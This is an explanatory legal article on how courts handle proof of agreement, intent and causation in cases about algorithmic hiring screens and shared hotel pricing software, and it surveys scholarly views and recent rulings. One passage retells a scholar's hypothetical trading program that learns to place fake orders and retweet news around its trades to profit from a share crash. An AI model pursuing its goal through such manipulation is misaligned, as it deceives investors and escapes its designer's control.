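# Evidentiary standards in court cases about algorithmic decisions

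## What a claimant must prove, and at which stage of a case

Evidentiary standards are the rules that determine who must prove a disputed fact in court, how convincing the proof must be, and what material each side can demand from the other. Courts now apply them to algorithmic decisions, which are choices that software makes or largely shapes, such as the rent on a flat, who gets a job interview or a loan, and which posts a social network shows or removes. Judges have mostly had to use rules that lawmakers and earlier courts designed for human conduct. Landlords who fix rents together hold meetings or send messages, and a prejudiced manager may tell a colleague what he thinks. With a program, claimants often have little more than its outputs to use as evidence against the people and companies responsible for it.

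A program usually involves two kinds of organisation. The operator is the company or public body that uses it to make or shape decisions, and the vendor is the company that builds it and supplies it to operators.

In a hypothetical case, a woman applies to a hospital for a job as a maintenance technician. The hospital runs every application through a screening program bought from a vendor. The program gives her a low score, and a recruiter looks at it and sends a rejection the same evening. She has the qualifications in the advertisement, but she spent two years out of work after the birth of a child. She suspects that a man with her record would have got an interview, but her only evidence is the rejection e-mail.

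### Burden and standard of proof

The burden of proof is the duty to convince the court of a fact or lose on that point. The standard of proof is how convinced the court must be. In an American civil case, the claimant (called the "plaintiff") normally carries the burden, and the standard is the "preponderance of the evidence". *Civil Cases*, a public guide from the federal judiciary, explains this as more likely than not. If the jurors in the applicant's case think it exactly as likely as not that her sex played a part, she loses.

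Who must prove a fact and how strong the proof must be are separate questions. In *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), sales representatives for a food distributor sued for overtime pay, and the company replied that they were exempt as outside salesmen. Everyone accepted that the company had to prove the exemption, but the parties disputed the standard of proof. The lower courts had required "clear and convincing" evidence, a considerably higher standard than the usual preponderance of the evidence. The Supreme Court unanimously chose the preponderance standard, partly because it divides the risk of a wrong result about equally between the two sides.

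The employees in that case argued that the law should demand more of employers because employers hold most of the relevant evidence. The Supreme Court answered that employers also hold most of the evidence in job discrimination cases under Title VII, the main federal statute on the subject, and that the ordinary standard still applies there. So the rejected applicant does not get a lighter burden of proof just because the hospital and the vendor hold the scores, the code and the test results. American procedure does give her a chance to obtain them if her case lasts long enough.

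### From complaint to trial

A civil case in federal court begins with a complaint, in which the claimant describes what happened and what she wants the court to order. The defendant can respond with a motion to dismiss, an early request to end the case because the facts alleged would not amount to a legal claim. To decide the motion, the judge looks only at the complaint and assumes its factual allegations are true.

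A claimant needs no evidence to file a case in federal court. A Delaware law requires a patient suing a doctor to file a medical professional's sworn statement supporting the claim. In *Berk v. Choy* (2026), the Supreme Court held that this law does not apply in federal court, because the federal rules require only a short statement of the claim at the outset. The justices acknowledged that claimants can therefore fairly easily put defendants through the next stage of a case even when the claim will probably fail.

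Allegations must still meet a threshold. The leading case on it arose after Congress opened local telephone markets to newcomers in 1996. Subscribers sued the four large regional companies, which allegedly controlled 90 percent or more of local service in the mainland states. The subscribers alleged that each company had obstructed newcomers in its own region and that none had seriously tried to enter the others' regions. From these similarities they inferred a conspiracy that violated section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American antitrust provision that forbids agreements in restraint of trade.

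In *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court rejected the subscribers' complaint. It held that a complaint must allege enough facts to make an agreement plausible, so that one could reasonably expect discovery to produce evidence of it. The agreement need not be probable, and a judge must let a plausible claim proceed even if success seems unlikely. The complaint failed because the companies' behaviour had an obvious innocent explanation. Each had its own reason to resist newcomers, and former monopolists could be expected to stay in their own territories without an agreement.

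Much of this reasoning was based on the cost of discovery. The majority cited a 1999 memorandum saying that discovery can account for up to 90 percent of the cost of a lawsuit when the parties use it actively, and it feared that defendants would settle weak cases to avoid that expense. The dissenting justices trusted trial judges to limit discovery, but the majority did not, reasoning that a judge supervising discovery knows less about the case than either party does.

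In *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009), the Court extended the plausibility test to all federal civil cases. This ended a disagreement among lower courts over whether the test applied beyond antitrust, according to the law firm Faegre Baker Daniels in *Supreme Court Decides Ashcroft v. Iqbal*. Many commentators were alarmed and predicted that judges would dismiss cases before claimants could obtain the evidence they needed, as the law review article *Notice Pleading's Quiet Return* (2025) recounts. This risk is especially high in cases about software, because the facts that would make a claim plausible may exist only inside the defendant's system. The applicant would have to build her complaint from what an outsider can see, such as the vendor's advertising, published studies of similar programs, or the experience of other women whom the hospital turned down.

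If her complaint survives, the case moves to discovery, where each side must hand over relevant documents, data and code. Her lawyers can ask for the scores of other applicants, the vendor's test reports and the hospital's instructions to recruiters. They can also question the recruiter under oath. Most of this never becomes public. According to a U.S. Courts guide for journalists, evidence exchanged in discovery is not part of the trial record, and settlement terms often stay private.

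After discovery the hospital will probably ask for summary judgment, a ruling without trial that the judge grants when the evidence leaves no material fact in dispute. To defeat the request, she must point to documents, data or testimony, rather than allegations, from which a reasonable jury could find in her favour. In an antitrust case, the claimant's evidence must also tend to rule out the possibility that the defendants acted independently.

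A trial is the only stage at which a jury, or a judge sitting without one, hears the witnesses and decides which account is more likely true. The overwhelming majority of cases end earlier, by a judge's order or by settlement, so most of what American courts have written about algorithmic decisions concerns what a claimant may try to prove.

Courts in continental Europe have nothing like American discovery. Each side mostly brings its own documents, though a judge may order either side to produce particular items. The standard of proof also differs. A German judge, for instance, must be personally convinced of a fact but does not need absolute certainty. A claimant who cannot see inside the defendant's system depends more on presumptions. Under a presumption, once she has shown one fact, the court assumes another until the defendant disproves it. European discrimination law works partly in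 this way.

### Agreement, intent and causation

What the applicant must prove depends on the wrong she alleges. The elements that recur in cases about software are agreement, intent and causation.

If she suspects several employers of acting together, her claim depends on whether they agreed to do so. Suppose that five hospitals in her city use the same screening program, that she once worked for one of them, and that the other four reject her within a week. Competing employers who promise not to hire one another's staff can break antitrust law. The agreement need not be written or spoken, since the Supreme Court in *Twombly* repeated the older formula that it may be "tacit or express", but there must be some meeting of minds. The four rejections are parallel conduct, which means that competitors acted alike. Parallel conduct is circumstantial evidence, a fact from which a court may infer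 another fact, and it does not prove an agreement on its own. Here it is equally consistent with a secret pact and with four hospitals separately buying a popular product that scored the same record in the same way.

To get further, she needs what antitrust lawyers call plus factors, which are facts that, together with the parallel conduct, make an agreement a fair inference. An e-mail in which the vendor assured each hospital that its rivals had promised to follow the scores would be a strong one. The parties in *Twombly* agreed that a claim would also pass if competitors all made complex and unprecedented changes to their pricing structure at the very same moment, with no other discernible reason. That example can be harder to apply when competitors share software, because the shared program gives them a reason to change prices together, and the whole dispute may be about whether that reason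 is innocent.

An applicant must prove intent if she claims disparate treatment, which is discrimination in which a protected trait, such as sex, was a reason for the decision. Under the Supreme Court's *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), which took its definition from the general law of civil wrongs, a person intends a consequence if he wants it or believes it is substantially certain to follow from his actions. A hospital manager who switches on a program knowing that it will turn away applicants with long career breaks intends those rejections in this sense. To prove disparate treatment, the applicant must also show that sex was a reason for them, for example that the manager chose the setting to keep mothers off the night shift. A claim of disparate impact requires no motive and rests on a neutral practice whose results are unequal and unjustified.

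Causation has two parts. The basic one is the "but for" test, under which the claimant must show that the outcome would have been different without the alleged cause. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), where employees sued after being fired for being gay or transgender, the Supreme Court described the method as changing one thing at a time and seeing whether the result changes. An event can have several such causes. If one driver ran a red light and the other failed to signal, each may have caused the crash. So the hospital could not disprove causation by showing that the career break also lowered the applicant's score, as long as her sex made the difference as well. Since 1991, Title VII has also offered claimants a looser test, under which it can be enough that the trait was a "motivating factor" in the decision, even if the outcome would have been the same without it.

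An expert with access to a screening program can apply the "but for" test more concretely than is usually possible, by submitting the same application twice and changing only the sex. Nobody can rerun a human manager's decision this way. The difficulty is deciding what to change. If the program has no field for sex, the score stays the same. If the expert removes the two-year break instead, the score may rise sharply. Whether that shows discrimination depends on how the program treats men with the same break. If it penalises them less, the case resembles one that *Bostock* discusses, in which an employer refused to hire women with young children and was liable although parenthood also played a part. If it penalises them equally, disparate treatment becomes hard to show, and the claimant would probably do better with disparate impact.

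The other part is proximate cause, which requires a reasonably direct link between the wrongful act and the harm. *Staub* is a useful model because a screening score, like the reports in that case, comes to the decision-maker from someone or something else. Vincent Staub was a hospital technician and an army reservist. Two supervisors who resented his military duties reported him for breaking workplace rules, and a personnel executive with no such hostility reviewed his file and fired him. A jury awarded him $57,640, an appeals court overturned the verdict because the executive had looked into the matter herself, and the Supreme Court reversed the appeals court. The justices held that the executive's use of her own judgement did not automatically make the supervisors' bias too remote a cause of the firing. They left open whether the case needed a new trial, since the jury instructions had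 not quite matched the rule they laid down.

On that reasoning, the recruiter who read the applicant's score does not necessarily break the causal chain between the program and the rejection. The comparison is limited, though, because Staub's supervisors were employees who wanted him gone. A score has no motive, so a court would still have to find a person who had one. Justice Alito, who agreed with the result in *Staub* but not with the reasoning, would have applied a narrower rule. In his view, a decision-maker does not hand over the decision by relying on information from someone else, just as a judge does not by believing a witness.

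### Written rules and learned behaviour

How hard these elements are to prove depends a good deal on how the program came to behave as it does. In rule-based software, a programmer writes the instructions. The hospital's program might contain a line that subtracts twenty points for any career break longer than a year. An expert can read that line, and a lawyer can ask who wrote it, when, and at whose request.

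Learned software gets its behaviour from data. The vendor might train it on ten years of the hospital's past applications, each marked with whether the person got the job. Training would adjust thousands or millions of numbers in the program until its scores matched those past choices. If the hospital had seldom hired people with career breaks, the program could come to mark them down even though nobody had decided that it should. The expert who inspects the program finds arithmetic and a long list of numbers, often with no single number that represents a career break.

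*The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (Bathaee, 2018) explains why machine-learning programs can be hard for courts to assess. Legal tests of intent and causation rely on evidence such as e-mails, memos and testimony under cross-examination. A machine-learning program may give no reasons that a person can follow, and its makers may honestly be unable to explain why it gave an applicant a low score, or may have had no way to predict that it would. On this view, the program's behavior is weak evidence of what the people behind it intended.

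The argument that opaque programs prevent proof is stronger for intent than for causation. A program that nobody understands can still be run ten thousand times with one detail changed, and the results are evidence of what affects its scores. People also make choices throughout its development. The guide to artificial intelligence in the National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), written for American judges, divides development into steps that include specifying the problem, preparing the data, testing, and monitoring after release. Each step can produce documents, and a test report that shows women scored lower and names the manager who read it may help the applicant more than the code. But she would need the version of the program that scored her, and the vendor may have retrained it since.

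All of that comes after a motion to dismiss. A judge who denies one has decided that the claimant's allegations would amount to a legal wrong if true, and that they are plausible enough to justify looking for proof. The judge has not examined the program and has assumed the truth of allegations that the defendant may later disprove. When a federal judge in 2024 let parts of a discrimination suit go forward against Workday, a vendor of hiring software, the ruling did not establish whether Workday's products disadvantage anyone. A dismissal would not have established this either, since a claimant can lose at that stage simply because she could not see enough of the system to describe what it did.

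## Three views of what software behaviour can prove

Lawyers, judges and scholars disagree about how much a program's behaviour can prove about the people who built or used it, and most of their arguments fit one of three views. On the tool view, software is like any other tool, and a claimant must prove human wrongdoing in the usual way. On the inference view, how a system works and what it produces can support a finding against the people behind it, even without a revealing e-mail. On the explanation view, whoever controls a system that outsiders cannot understand should have to explain it in court or bear the consequences. Some people draw on more than one view, and the best-known test for pricing software has supporters on opposite sides of the same case.

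### The tool view

Guests of casino-hotels in Las Vegas and Atlantic City sued over Rainmaker, a program that recommends room rates to many competing hotels. They alleged a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, an agreement among competitors (the spokes) formed through a common supplier (the hub). The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research centre that promotes economic analysis in law, filed a brief supporting the hotels in each case.

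ICLE compares the program to the revenue managers whose work it replaced. Hotels have long employed these managers to look up rivals' public prices, study demand and recommend a rate that the hotel can accept or reject. ICLE argues that if people may lawfully do this work, a company does nothing wrong by automating it. It also compares the program to simpler tools. Several gas stations might use Excel spreadsheets with the same pricing formulas, retailers might buy price surveys from the same market research firm, and manufacturers might set production with the same forecasting software. Competitors could behave alike in all these cases, and few people would call them conspirators. In the Las Vegas brief, ICLE added that there was "no basis for distinguishing" these examples from what the guests alleged.

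The examples are persuasive because a company has a good reason to buy such a tool whatever its rivals do. ICLE adds that competitors who try to keep prices high face a "prisoner's dilemma", in which each can earn more by undercutting the others, so the arrangement tends to fail unless something sustains it. A hotel that can override Rainmaker's recommendation can still undercut its rivals, and a casino-hotel has an extra reason to do so, since a guest who comes for a cheap room may also gamble. ICLE cites the economists Jeanine Miklós-Thal and Catherine Tucker, who found that better demand forecasts make firms more tempted to undercut each other when customers are likely to pay high prices.

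ICLE also worries that if sharing a vendor were enough to suggest a conspiracy, a vendor could safely sell to only one company in each local market. Small companies, which cannot afford to build their own software, would lose the most. Many others would face the expense of discovery just for buying a popular product.

The comparison is weakest on where the information comes from. A gas station learns nothing about its rivals from a spreadsheet formula. It may learn about them from a price survey, but a survey of posted prices is very different from a service that collects each retailer's confidential plans for next week. ICLE treats this difference as important, and says the guests never alleged that Rainmaker used one hotel's confidential data to advise another. The strength of the spreadsheet example therefore depends on whether the software did so, which the guests could not check when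 they wrote their complaints.

ICLE concedes that some uses of pricing software are unlawful, such as when competitors agree to fix prices and then use a program to maintain the agreement. But it rejects inferring such an agreement from the shared program.

### The inference view

Both sides now use a comparison from a 2017 speech by Maureen Ohlhausen, *Should We Fear The Things That Go Beep In the Night?* She was then acting chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law, and much of the speech supports the tool view. She imagined three gas stations around the only stoplight in a desert town. Every Monday morning one owner raises his price by five cents for four hours. In time the others copy him, and all three keep the higher price. None of them has broken the law, because each decided alone. They could also legally buy binoculars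 to read each other's signs, and Ohlhausen sees companies' use of software to watch the market the same way.

Ohlhausen's answer changes when competitors all give their confidential pricing strategies to one vendor, whose algorithm then recommends the prices that would earn the industry as a whole the most. She told her audience to replace the word "algorithm" with "a guy named Bob". Bob may not collect confidential strategies from every competitor and then tell them all what to charge, so an algorithm probably may not either.

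The Bob test gives software no special treatment, but it does affect what evidence a claimant looks for. She can build a case from how the system works, by showing which data each competitor sends in, whether the vendor combines them and what recommendations come back, without proving that the competitors met. She would still need evidence that they knew about the vendor's other clients, because competitors who each hire Bob without that knowledge have agreed to nothing with one another.

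ICLE read the test in the hotels' favour. The Third Circuit applied it in the guests' favour in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026) and said that ICLE's examples oversimplified the allegations. The ruling let the Atlantic City case proceed but made no findings of fact.

Ohlhausen, Owings and Allen (2024), in *What About Bob?*, concluded that the test was still sound seven years after the speech. Their law firm represents a defendant in a similar suit over rents. They treat the case of David Topkins as an easy one. He agreed prices with rival poster sellers on Amazon's marketplace, wrote code to apply the agreement, and pleaded guilty. The government had evidence of the sellers' discussions, so it did not need to infer anything from the code. For harder cases, they advise companies to ask how much discretion users keep, whether the program learns from public or non-public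 data, and whether it can manipulate market conditions to learn from the results. The Bob test gives less guidance on the last question, because no human adviser could run thousands of small price experiments a day.

The American Antitrust Institute, an advocacy group that supported the Atlantic City guests, goes further. It argues that courts developed plus factors to identify collusion between humans, and that these do not help with algorithms, because rivals who use the same provider can coordinate without communicating or making an express agreement. The Bob test does not support this argument by itself, because the gas station owners also coordinate without communicating, and Ohlhausen considers them innocent. Her reason is that a court would have no sensible remedy, since it would have to order each owner to ignore the prices posted across the street. That reason is much weaker for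 a shared vendor, because a court could order the vendor to stop using one client's confidential data to advise another.

In discrimination cases, the inference view relies on testing. Kim and Eisler (2026), in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, argue that software makes unequal results easier to expose than human judgement does. The two law professors are writing about disparate impact, and their argument rests on three properties of algorithms:

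- **Consistency.** A program applies the same criteria to every application, whereas a manager's opinion of the same CV may change with his mood or the time of day. Language models do vary their answers, but Kim and Eisler cite an experiment in which such models scored about 361,000 CVs and the racial and gender gaps stayed stable.
- **Replicability.** An expert can run the program again with altered inputs.
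- **Flatness.** A program has one set of inputs and weights, so nobody has to separate the effects of written criteria, office culture and unconscious prejudice.

A screening program helps a claimant under Title VII because it is a single practice, and she must identify the "particular employment practice" that causes the disparity. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million claims proceed together because thousands of managers had each used their own discretion. Once the claimant shows that the program produces unequal results, the employer must prove that it is job-related and necessary. That means justifying particular features and their weights, which are easier to attack than a manager's "holistic judgment." The claimant can also win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. Her expert can look for one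 by dropping a feature or retraining the model on other data, and measuring the difference.

Kim and Eisler overstate how clean the evidence will be when they write that an algorithm is always consistent. A vendor may retrain its model between one applicant and the next, and a recruiter may follow some scores and ignore others. Kim and Eisler do concede that successful suits of this kind are rare, which is a larger problem. Applicants often do not know that a program screened them, and each sees only her own result, so much discrimination never comes to light. Kim and Eisler would let testers send in invented applications, as testers already do in housing cases. They would also make companies report outcomes by group, and would give regulators a right to aggregate results but not to source code. Until something like this happens, the ability to test a program mostly benefits the company that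 holds it.

The disparate impact doctrine is also in dispute. In a June 2026 memo, the Trump administration indicated that, on constitutional grounds, it would stop pursuing disparate impact claims. That leaves more of the enforcement to private claimants, who have the least information.

### The explanation view

Testing a program's outputs does little for a claimant who must prove what its creator had in mind. In a 2018 article on intent, causation and black-box AI, the lawyer Bathaee illustrates this with a hypothetical trading program. Its designer connects a neural network, which is software that learns from data, to share prices, news feeds and a Twitter account, and gives it the single goal of making a profit. Within months it is consistently profitable. It places many orders and withdraws some, and it has learned to retweet news articles before and after it trades. One day a share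 that it often trades crashes within seconds, and the program makes money. Investors sue for fraud, alleging that the withdrawn orders were fakes and that the retweets spread false statements.

To win, the investors must prove that the designer meant to deceive or manipulate. He replies that he planned neither tactic and that the retweeting surprised him. With older trading software, a programmer could testify about what his client had told him to build. Here nobody asked for the tactics, and nobody can tell from the network what part the retweets played. Bathaee concludes that if liability depends on whether the creator intended the effect, there will almost never be any.

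He finds similar problems where a legal test depends on the reasons for a decision. A bank that values homes with AI can say it sincerely believed the figures, and an investor may be unable to show that the program gave too little weight to floor area. Causation tests often depend on whether the defendant could have foreseen the harm, which is hard to establish when the program found its own strategy. A claimant in federal court must also show, before discovery, that her injury is "fairly traceable" to what the defendant did.

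How badly these tests fail depends on how opaque the system is. An expert can probe a "weak" black box and roughly rank its inputs by importance, but cannot do even that with a "strong" one. Bathaee calls these idealisations, and the strong kind is probably rare among programs that an expert can rerun with one input changed. The trading program poses a different problem, because an expert could rerun the program but not the market that reacted to it.

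Bathaee proposes a sliding scale that depends on how closely people supervise a system and how well they can understand it. He opposes a legal minimum of transparency because the most capable systems may never meet it, and because regulators would end up making design decisions. He also opposes blanket strict liability, meaning liability without fault. He argues that a developer who cannot predict a harm cannot take precautions against it, and that only large companies could accept the risk.

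| | Transparent system | Black box |
|---|---|---|
| **More supervision** | Courts apply the ordinary tests of intent and causation. | Relying on a system without understanding it is evidence of the user's intent and of the harm he could foresee. |
| **Less supervision** | Courts relax those tests and ask whether the creator or user was careless in designing, testing or monitoring the system. | The creator or user bears the risk, even for harm that he neither intended nor foresaw. |

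When an opaque system acts largely on its own, Bathaee would shift the burden of proof wherever the law requires reasons, so the company relying on the system would have to prove that the decisions were justified. On causation, a court would ask whether harm was a foreseeable result of deploying such a system, instead of whether anyone could have foreseen the particular harm. The investors could then argue that it was unreasonable to give the trading program a Twitter account at all.

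Bathaee models his scheme on the law on employers, who can be liable for carelessly hiring, training or supervising an employee, and sometimes for the employee's wrongs regardless of their own care. He would apply the stricter second rule in risky settings such as medical procedures and interconnected markets, and he accepts that it would amount to strict liability there. He concedes that the ordinary tests work reasonably well when people supervise the AI or can understand it. His scheme would require changes to many laws, so it is mainly an argument for reform.

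Kim and Eisler's main reply is that "human cognition is the original black box". Nobody can inspect a manager's mind either, so disparate impact law looks at results instead. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court judged an employer's diploma and testing requirements by their consequences. On this argument, an opaque model's unequal results can still be measured, and a company that cannot explain its model will later struggle to prove that the model is necessary.

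This is a good answer for claims that require no motive. It does not help claimants who must prove intent, such as the investors in the trading example or people who bring constitutional discrimination claims against the government. Even under Title VII, the employer does not have to justify anything until the claimant has shown a disparity, which requires data.

### Where the views part

Suppose competing hotels send private data to one vendor and usually follow its advice. On the tool view, a court can find that the hotels agreed on prices only if there is evidence of an understanding among them beyond the shared subscription. On the inference view, it can be enough that each hotel knew how the vendor used everyone's data and went along with it. The explanation view contributes less here, because a hotel that can't explain a price may not have agreed on it with anyone.

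**Intent.** Supporters of the tool view look for a person who wanted the unlawful result. Supporters of the inference view would also look at how the system works and what it produces, and Kim and Eisler note that unequal results can help uncover a hidden motive. Bathaee would sometimes accept carelessness in place of intent. The objection is that this is unfair, because fraud is a more serious accusation than carelessness and often carries heavier penalties.

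All three views allow controlled tests of a program. They lead to different results when a test cannot establish the cause, for instance because the vendor has replaced the model or a person reviewed its output. On the tool view, the claimant ordinarily loses. Kim and Eisler would look at the pattern of results across many people. Under Bathaee's scheme, it could be enough that some kind of harm was a foreseeable result of using the system unsupervised.

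**Access to the system.** ICLE wants courts to require a plausible case before they allow discovery against a company. Kim and Eisler think that claimants often need outcome data to find out whether they have a case. Bathaee wants defendants to justify opaque systems in court but opposes general transparency rules, partly because even someone with access to the code may not be able to tell why the program acted as it did.

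**Unresolved doubt.** If a court is still unsure after hearing all the evidence, the claimant usually loses under the ordinary burden of proof. ICLE would keep this rule because it fears that courts will punish companies for using software that makes markets work better. In a disparate impact case, doubt about whether a disparity exists counts against the claimant, and doubt about whether the practice is necessary counts against the employer. Bathaee would have more of the doubt count against companies that let opaque systems act with little supervision. The best argument for this is that the company chose the system and could have tested it, limited it and kept records, while the claimant could do none of this. The argument is weaker against a company that did all of these things and still cannot explain why its program acted as it did.

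## American rulings on whether shared pricing software shows an agreement

American judges have considered this question mostly in cases about hotel rooms and rental apartments. Two federal appeals courts reached opposite results on the same product, Rainmaker, which the vendor Cendyn bought in 2019. Two federal trial judges have let renters sue over rent-setting programs, but they disagree about how much the renters must later prove. All four rulings were on motions to dismiss, so none of these judges found that anyone fixed prices.

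### The rules the judges applied

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, read literally, would forbid nearly every business contract, because every contract restrains the people who sign it. The Supreme Court therefore limits the section to unreasonable restraints, and judges decide which restraints are unreasonable in one of two ways.

Under the per se rule, certain agreements between competitors are illegal in themselves, and price-fixing is the standard example. The claimant must prove that the competitors agreed, but not that the agreement harmed the market. The defendants cannot avoid liability by showing that their prices were reasonable.

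Most other agreements, including ordinary contracts between a manufacturer and a shop, fall under the rule of reason. The claimant must first prove a substantial harm to competition in a defined market. The defendant must then show that the restraint also benefits competition. If the defendant succeeds, the claimant must show that less harmful means could have achieved the same benefit. This usually requires economists and years of price data, so the choice of rule can decide whether a case is worth bringing.

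In a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, lawyers call the agreement among the competitors the rim of the wheel. The per se rule applies only if that agreement exists, because otherwise the vendor merely has several customers.

Competitors rarely put an agreement with each other in writing, so claimants usually have to prove one through parallel conduct and plus factors. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey and Pennsylvania, recognises at least three kinds of plus factor: a motive to conspire, conduct against the defendant's own interest, and traditional evidence of conspiracy, such as proof that the defendants exchanged assurances. Conduct is against a company's interest if it would be irrational in a competitive market. The first two factors are often weak evidence when only a few companies serve a market, because those companies may keep prices high without any agreement,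 as Ohlhausen's three gas stations did.

An older case, *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), offers a more direct way to show an agreement. In 1934 the manager of two affiliated Texas cinema chains sent the same letter to eight film distributors, naming all eight as recipients. He asked them to stop cheaper cinemas from showing their films for less than 25 cents or as part of a double bill. The distributors largely complied in several Texas cities. The government had no direct evidence that they had discussed the request with each other, but the Supreme Court upheld the trial court's finding of a conspiracy. It was enough that each distributor knew the plan called for joint action, knew the others had received the same invitation, and took part. The Court also held it against the distributors that they had not called as witnesses the senior managers who made the decisions.

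Software vendors also make the same offer to many competitors, and their advertising often mentions who has already signed up. Renters have argued that this is an invitation of the same kind.

### Las Vegas: the same vendor and higher prices

The guests who sued over hotel prices on the Las Vegas Strip made two claims. The first alleged a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, in which the hotels agreed among themselves to license Cendyn's software and follow its recommendations. The trial judge dismissed this claim because the alleged facts did not support an inference that the hotels had agreed on anything. The guests initially appealed that ruling but later dropped the point. That left their second claim, that the separate licences between Cendyn and each hotel had together raised prices.

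In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*, Judge Bea (2025) rejected the guests' claim for the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for nine western states. He reasoned that the guests had shown an agreement, because a software licence is one. But it is not an agreement between competitors, because Cendyn does not rent out rooms, or an agreement along a supply chain, because nothing Cendyn supplies goes into making a hotel room available. He compared the company to a tax adviser, whose suggestions may raise a hotel's profits without making him part of the hotel trade. The licence therefore seemed to be an ordinary sales contract.

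He then asked whether the contract limited competition for rooms. The hotels had to pay for the software, but they could reject its prices and buy other products. The software also did not reduce their incentive to compete. Bea imagined several hotels that hire the same research firm, learn that guests like to sleep late, and all start charging for late check-out. These hotels would know the same thing about their customers, but each would still want to take business from the others.

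The guests relied on a 1960 case in which the Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction of a car dealers' association for circulating a price list that its members were free to ignore. Bea answered that the dealers had agreed on the list with one another, and that the guests no longer claimed the hotels had made such an agreement. He also refused to consider the licences' combined effect, since none harmed competition on its own. As there was no restraint to assess, the court did not apply the rule of reason.

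Two footnotes limit what the case decided. The guests alleged that each hotel sent Cendyn private prices and occupancy figures, but not that Cendyn used one hotel's figures to advise another. Bea wrote in footnote 8 that his analysis "might change" if they had alleged that Cendyn shared this information among the hotels. Footnote 11 leaves open whether a company restrains trade when it independently gives someone else the power to set its prices and keeps no right to refuse them. In another footnote, Bea added that a right to ignore the recommendations would not protect hotels that had agreed with each other to follow them. On 20 April 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, without ruling on whether the Ninth Circuit was right.

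The rule from *Gibson* is fairly narrow. A claimant must show more than that competitors bought the same advice and that prices then rose.

### Atlantic City: pooled data and rates that rose as rooms emptied

The trial judge in the Atlantic City case followed the first Las Vegas ruling and dismissed the guests' complaint. The six hotels had started using the software at different times over fourteen years, the guests had not alleged that Cendyn pooled the hotels' data, and each hotel could still set its own prices. The judge concluded that the alleged conspiracy had no rim, meaning no agreement among the hotels themselves. On 29 July 2026 the Third Circuit reversed the dismissal, based on a different reading of the complaint.

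The guests described a system connected directly to each hotel's booking records. It processed current room prices and occupancy that the public could not see together with the same data from the other hotels, and recommended new rates several times a day. The rates went into each hotel's system automatically. A hotel could change them only with a special override meant for "need and extreme circumstances", and Cendyn scored each hotel on how often it did so. According to the complaint, the hotels accepted the recommended price 90 percent of the time.

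The guests alleged that between 2017 and 2019 the hotels' combined occupancy fell by 8 percent while their room revenue rose by about 22 percent. By 2019 average daily rates had increased by between $14.77 and $60.46, depending on the hotel. In 2022 the hotels rented 5 percent fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25 percent more.

The important fact for the judges was that these hotels also make money from their guests' gambling. Casino revenue was about 72 percent of the industry's total in 2017, against 11 percent for rooms, according to state reports the court cited. A hotel in that position should cut its rates when it loses guests, unless it is confident that its rivals will not cut theirs. The court found that this supported an inference of collusion and wrote that "we can think of no other explanation".

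Other explanations are possible, and the hotels will no doubt offer them. In the same state reports, casino revenue was only about 55 percent of the total by 2019 and room revenue was 19 percent, so the hotels may have had less reason to sell rooms cheaply. Those shares could also be a result of the alleged scheme. In Las Vegas, the guests had similarly argued that software moved the hotels from filling rooms to maximising profit, and Bea replied that economists assume companies try to maximise profit.

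The figures also need work before they could persuade a jury, although their weaknesses did not matter on a motion to dismiss. American consumer prices rose by roughly 14 percent between 2019 and 2022, so a 25 percent increase in rates is about 9 percent after inflation. One of the hotels, the Hard Rock, opened only in 2018, so if the combined figures include it, some of the extra revenue came from extra rooms. The Hard Rock's own prices showed no clear trend, and its occupancy mostly rose.

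The hotels' strongest argument was probably that they had bought the software over a span of fourteen years, since conspirators usually start at about the same time. The court answered that the guests alleged that the conspiracy began by mid-2018, when all the hotels were using the program and rates had started to move together, not when each hotel bought it. The judges added that a program that learns from data may become useful for collusion only once enough competitors contribute data to it.

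The complaint also contained more traditional evidence. A former Cendyn vice president had encouraged hotels, in a trade publication, to avoid an "infamous 'race to the bottom'" when competition became fierce. Cendyn had allegedly led discussions with hotel managers about avoiding price wars. The guests also alleged that each hotel knew its recommendations used the others' private data, and knew that the others knew this. The Supreme Court relied on similar mutual knowledge in *Interstate Circuit*, though the Third Circuit analysed the guests' case through parallel conduct and plus factors.

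The trial judge had wanted more detail about how the algorithm passed information between the hotels. The appeals court refused to require it, because the guests could not explain proprietary software before discovery gave them access to it. The ruling helps claimants, but the guests still bear the burden of proof, and the vendor does not have to explain anything.

### Whether the two appeals courts disagree

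The Supreme Court is more likely to take up a question when appeals courts have answered it differently, so lawyers have argued about whether these two have. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) treats the rulings as largely reconcilable because the Atlantic City guests alleged that the hotels agreed with each other and that their data was pooled, while the Las Vegas guests had given up the first claim and had not alleged the second. Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels*, agree that pooling was the most meaningful difference but still see an arguable split, mainly because the two courts reached opposite results about the same vendor, product and industry.

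Arnold & Porter has the better argument about what the courts held. A judge could follow both rulings by dismissing a claim about separate licences and allowing a claim about a pooled system that every hotel knew about. Footnote 8 of the Las Vegas ruling comes close to suggesting this approach.

The courts do seem to disagree about how to read the evidence. Arnold & Porter lists the hotels' use of the recommendations as another difference between the cases, but both groups of guests relied on the same 90 percent figure, which Cendyn advertised as its clients' acceptance rate. The Ninth Circuit noted that the actual rate for the Las Vegas hotels was not in the record, and Bea thought that a hotel might follow the software just because it trusted the recommendations. The Third Circuit treated 90 percent as the defendants' own compliance rate and as support for inferring an agreement. Both groups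 also alleged that hotel staff needed permission to override a price, but only the Atlantic City guests added that overrides were for extreme circumstances and that Cendyn kept track.

The rulings are also in tension over what hotels' knowledge shows. Bea wrote that hotels that chose Cendyn knowing their rivals used it would only be engaging in parallel conduct. In the Atlantic City case, it was enough at this stage that the hotels knew what the program did with everyone's data and expected their rivals to keep their rates up. The two positions are compatible, but a complaint that shows knowledge of the rivals' subscriptions and only a suspicion of data pooling would probably do better in Philadelphia than in San Francisco.

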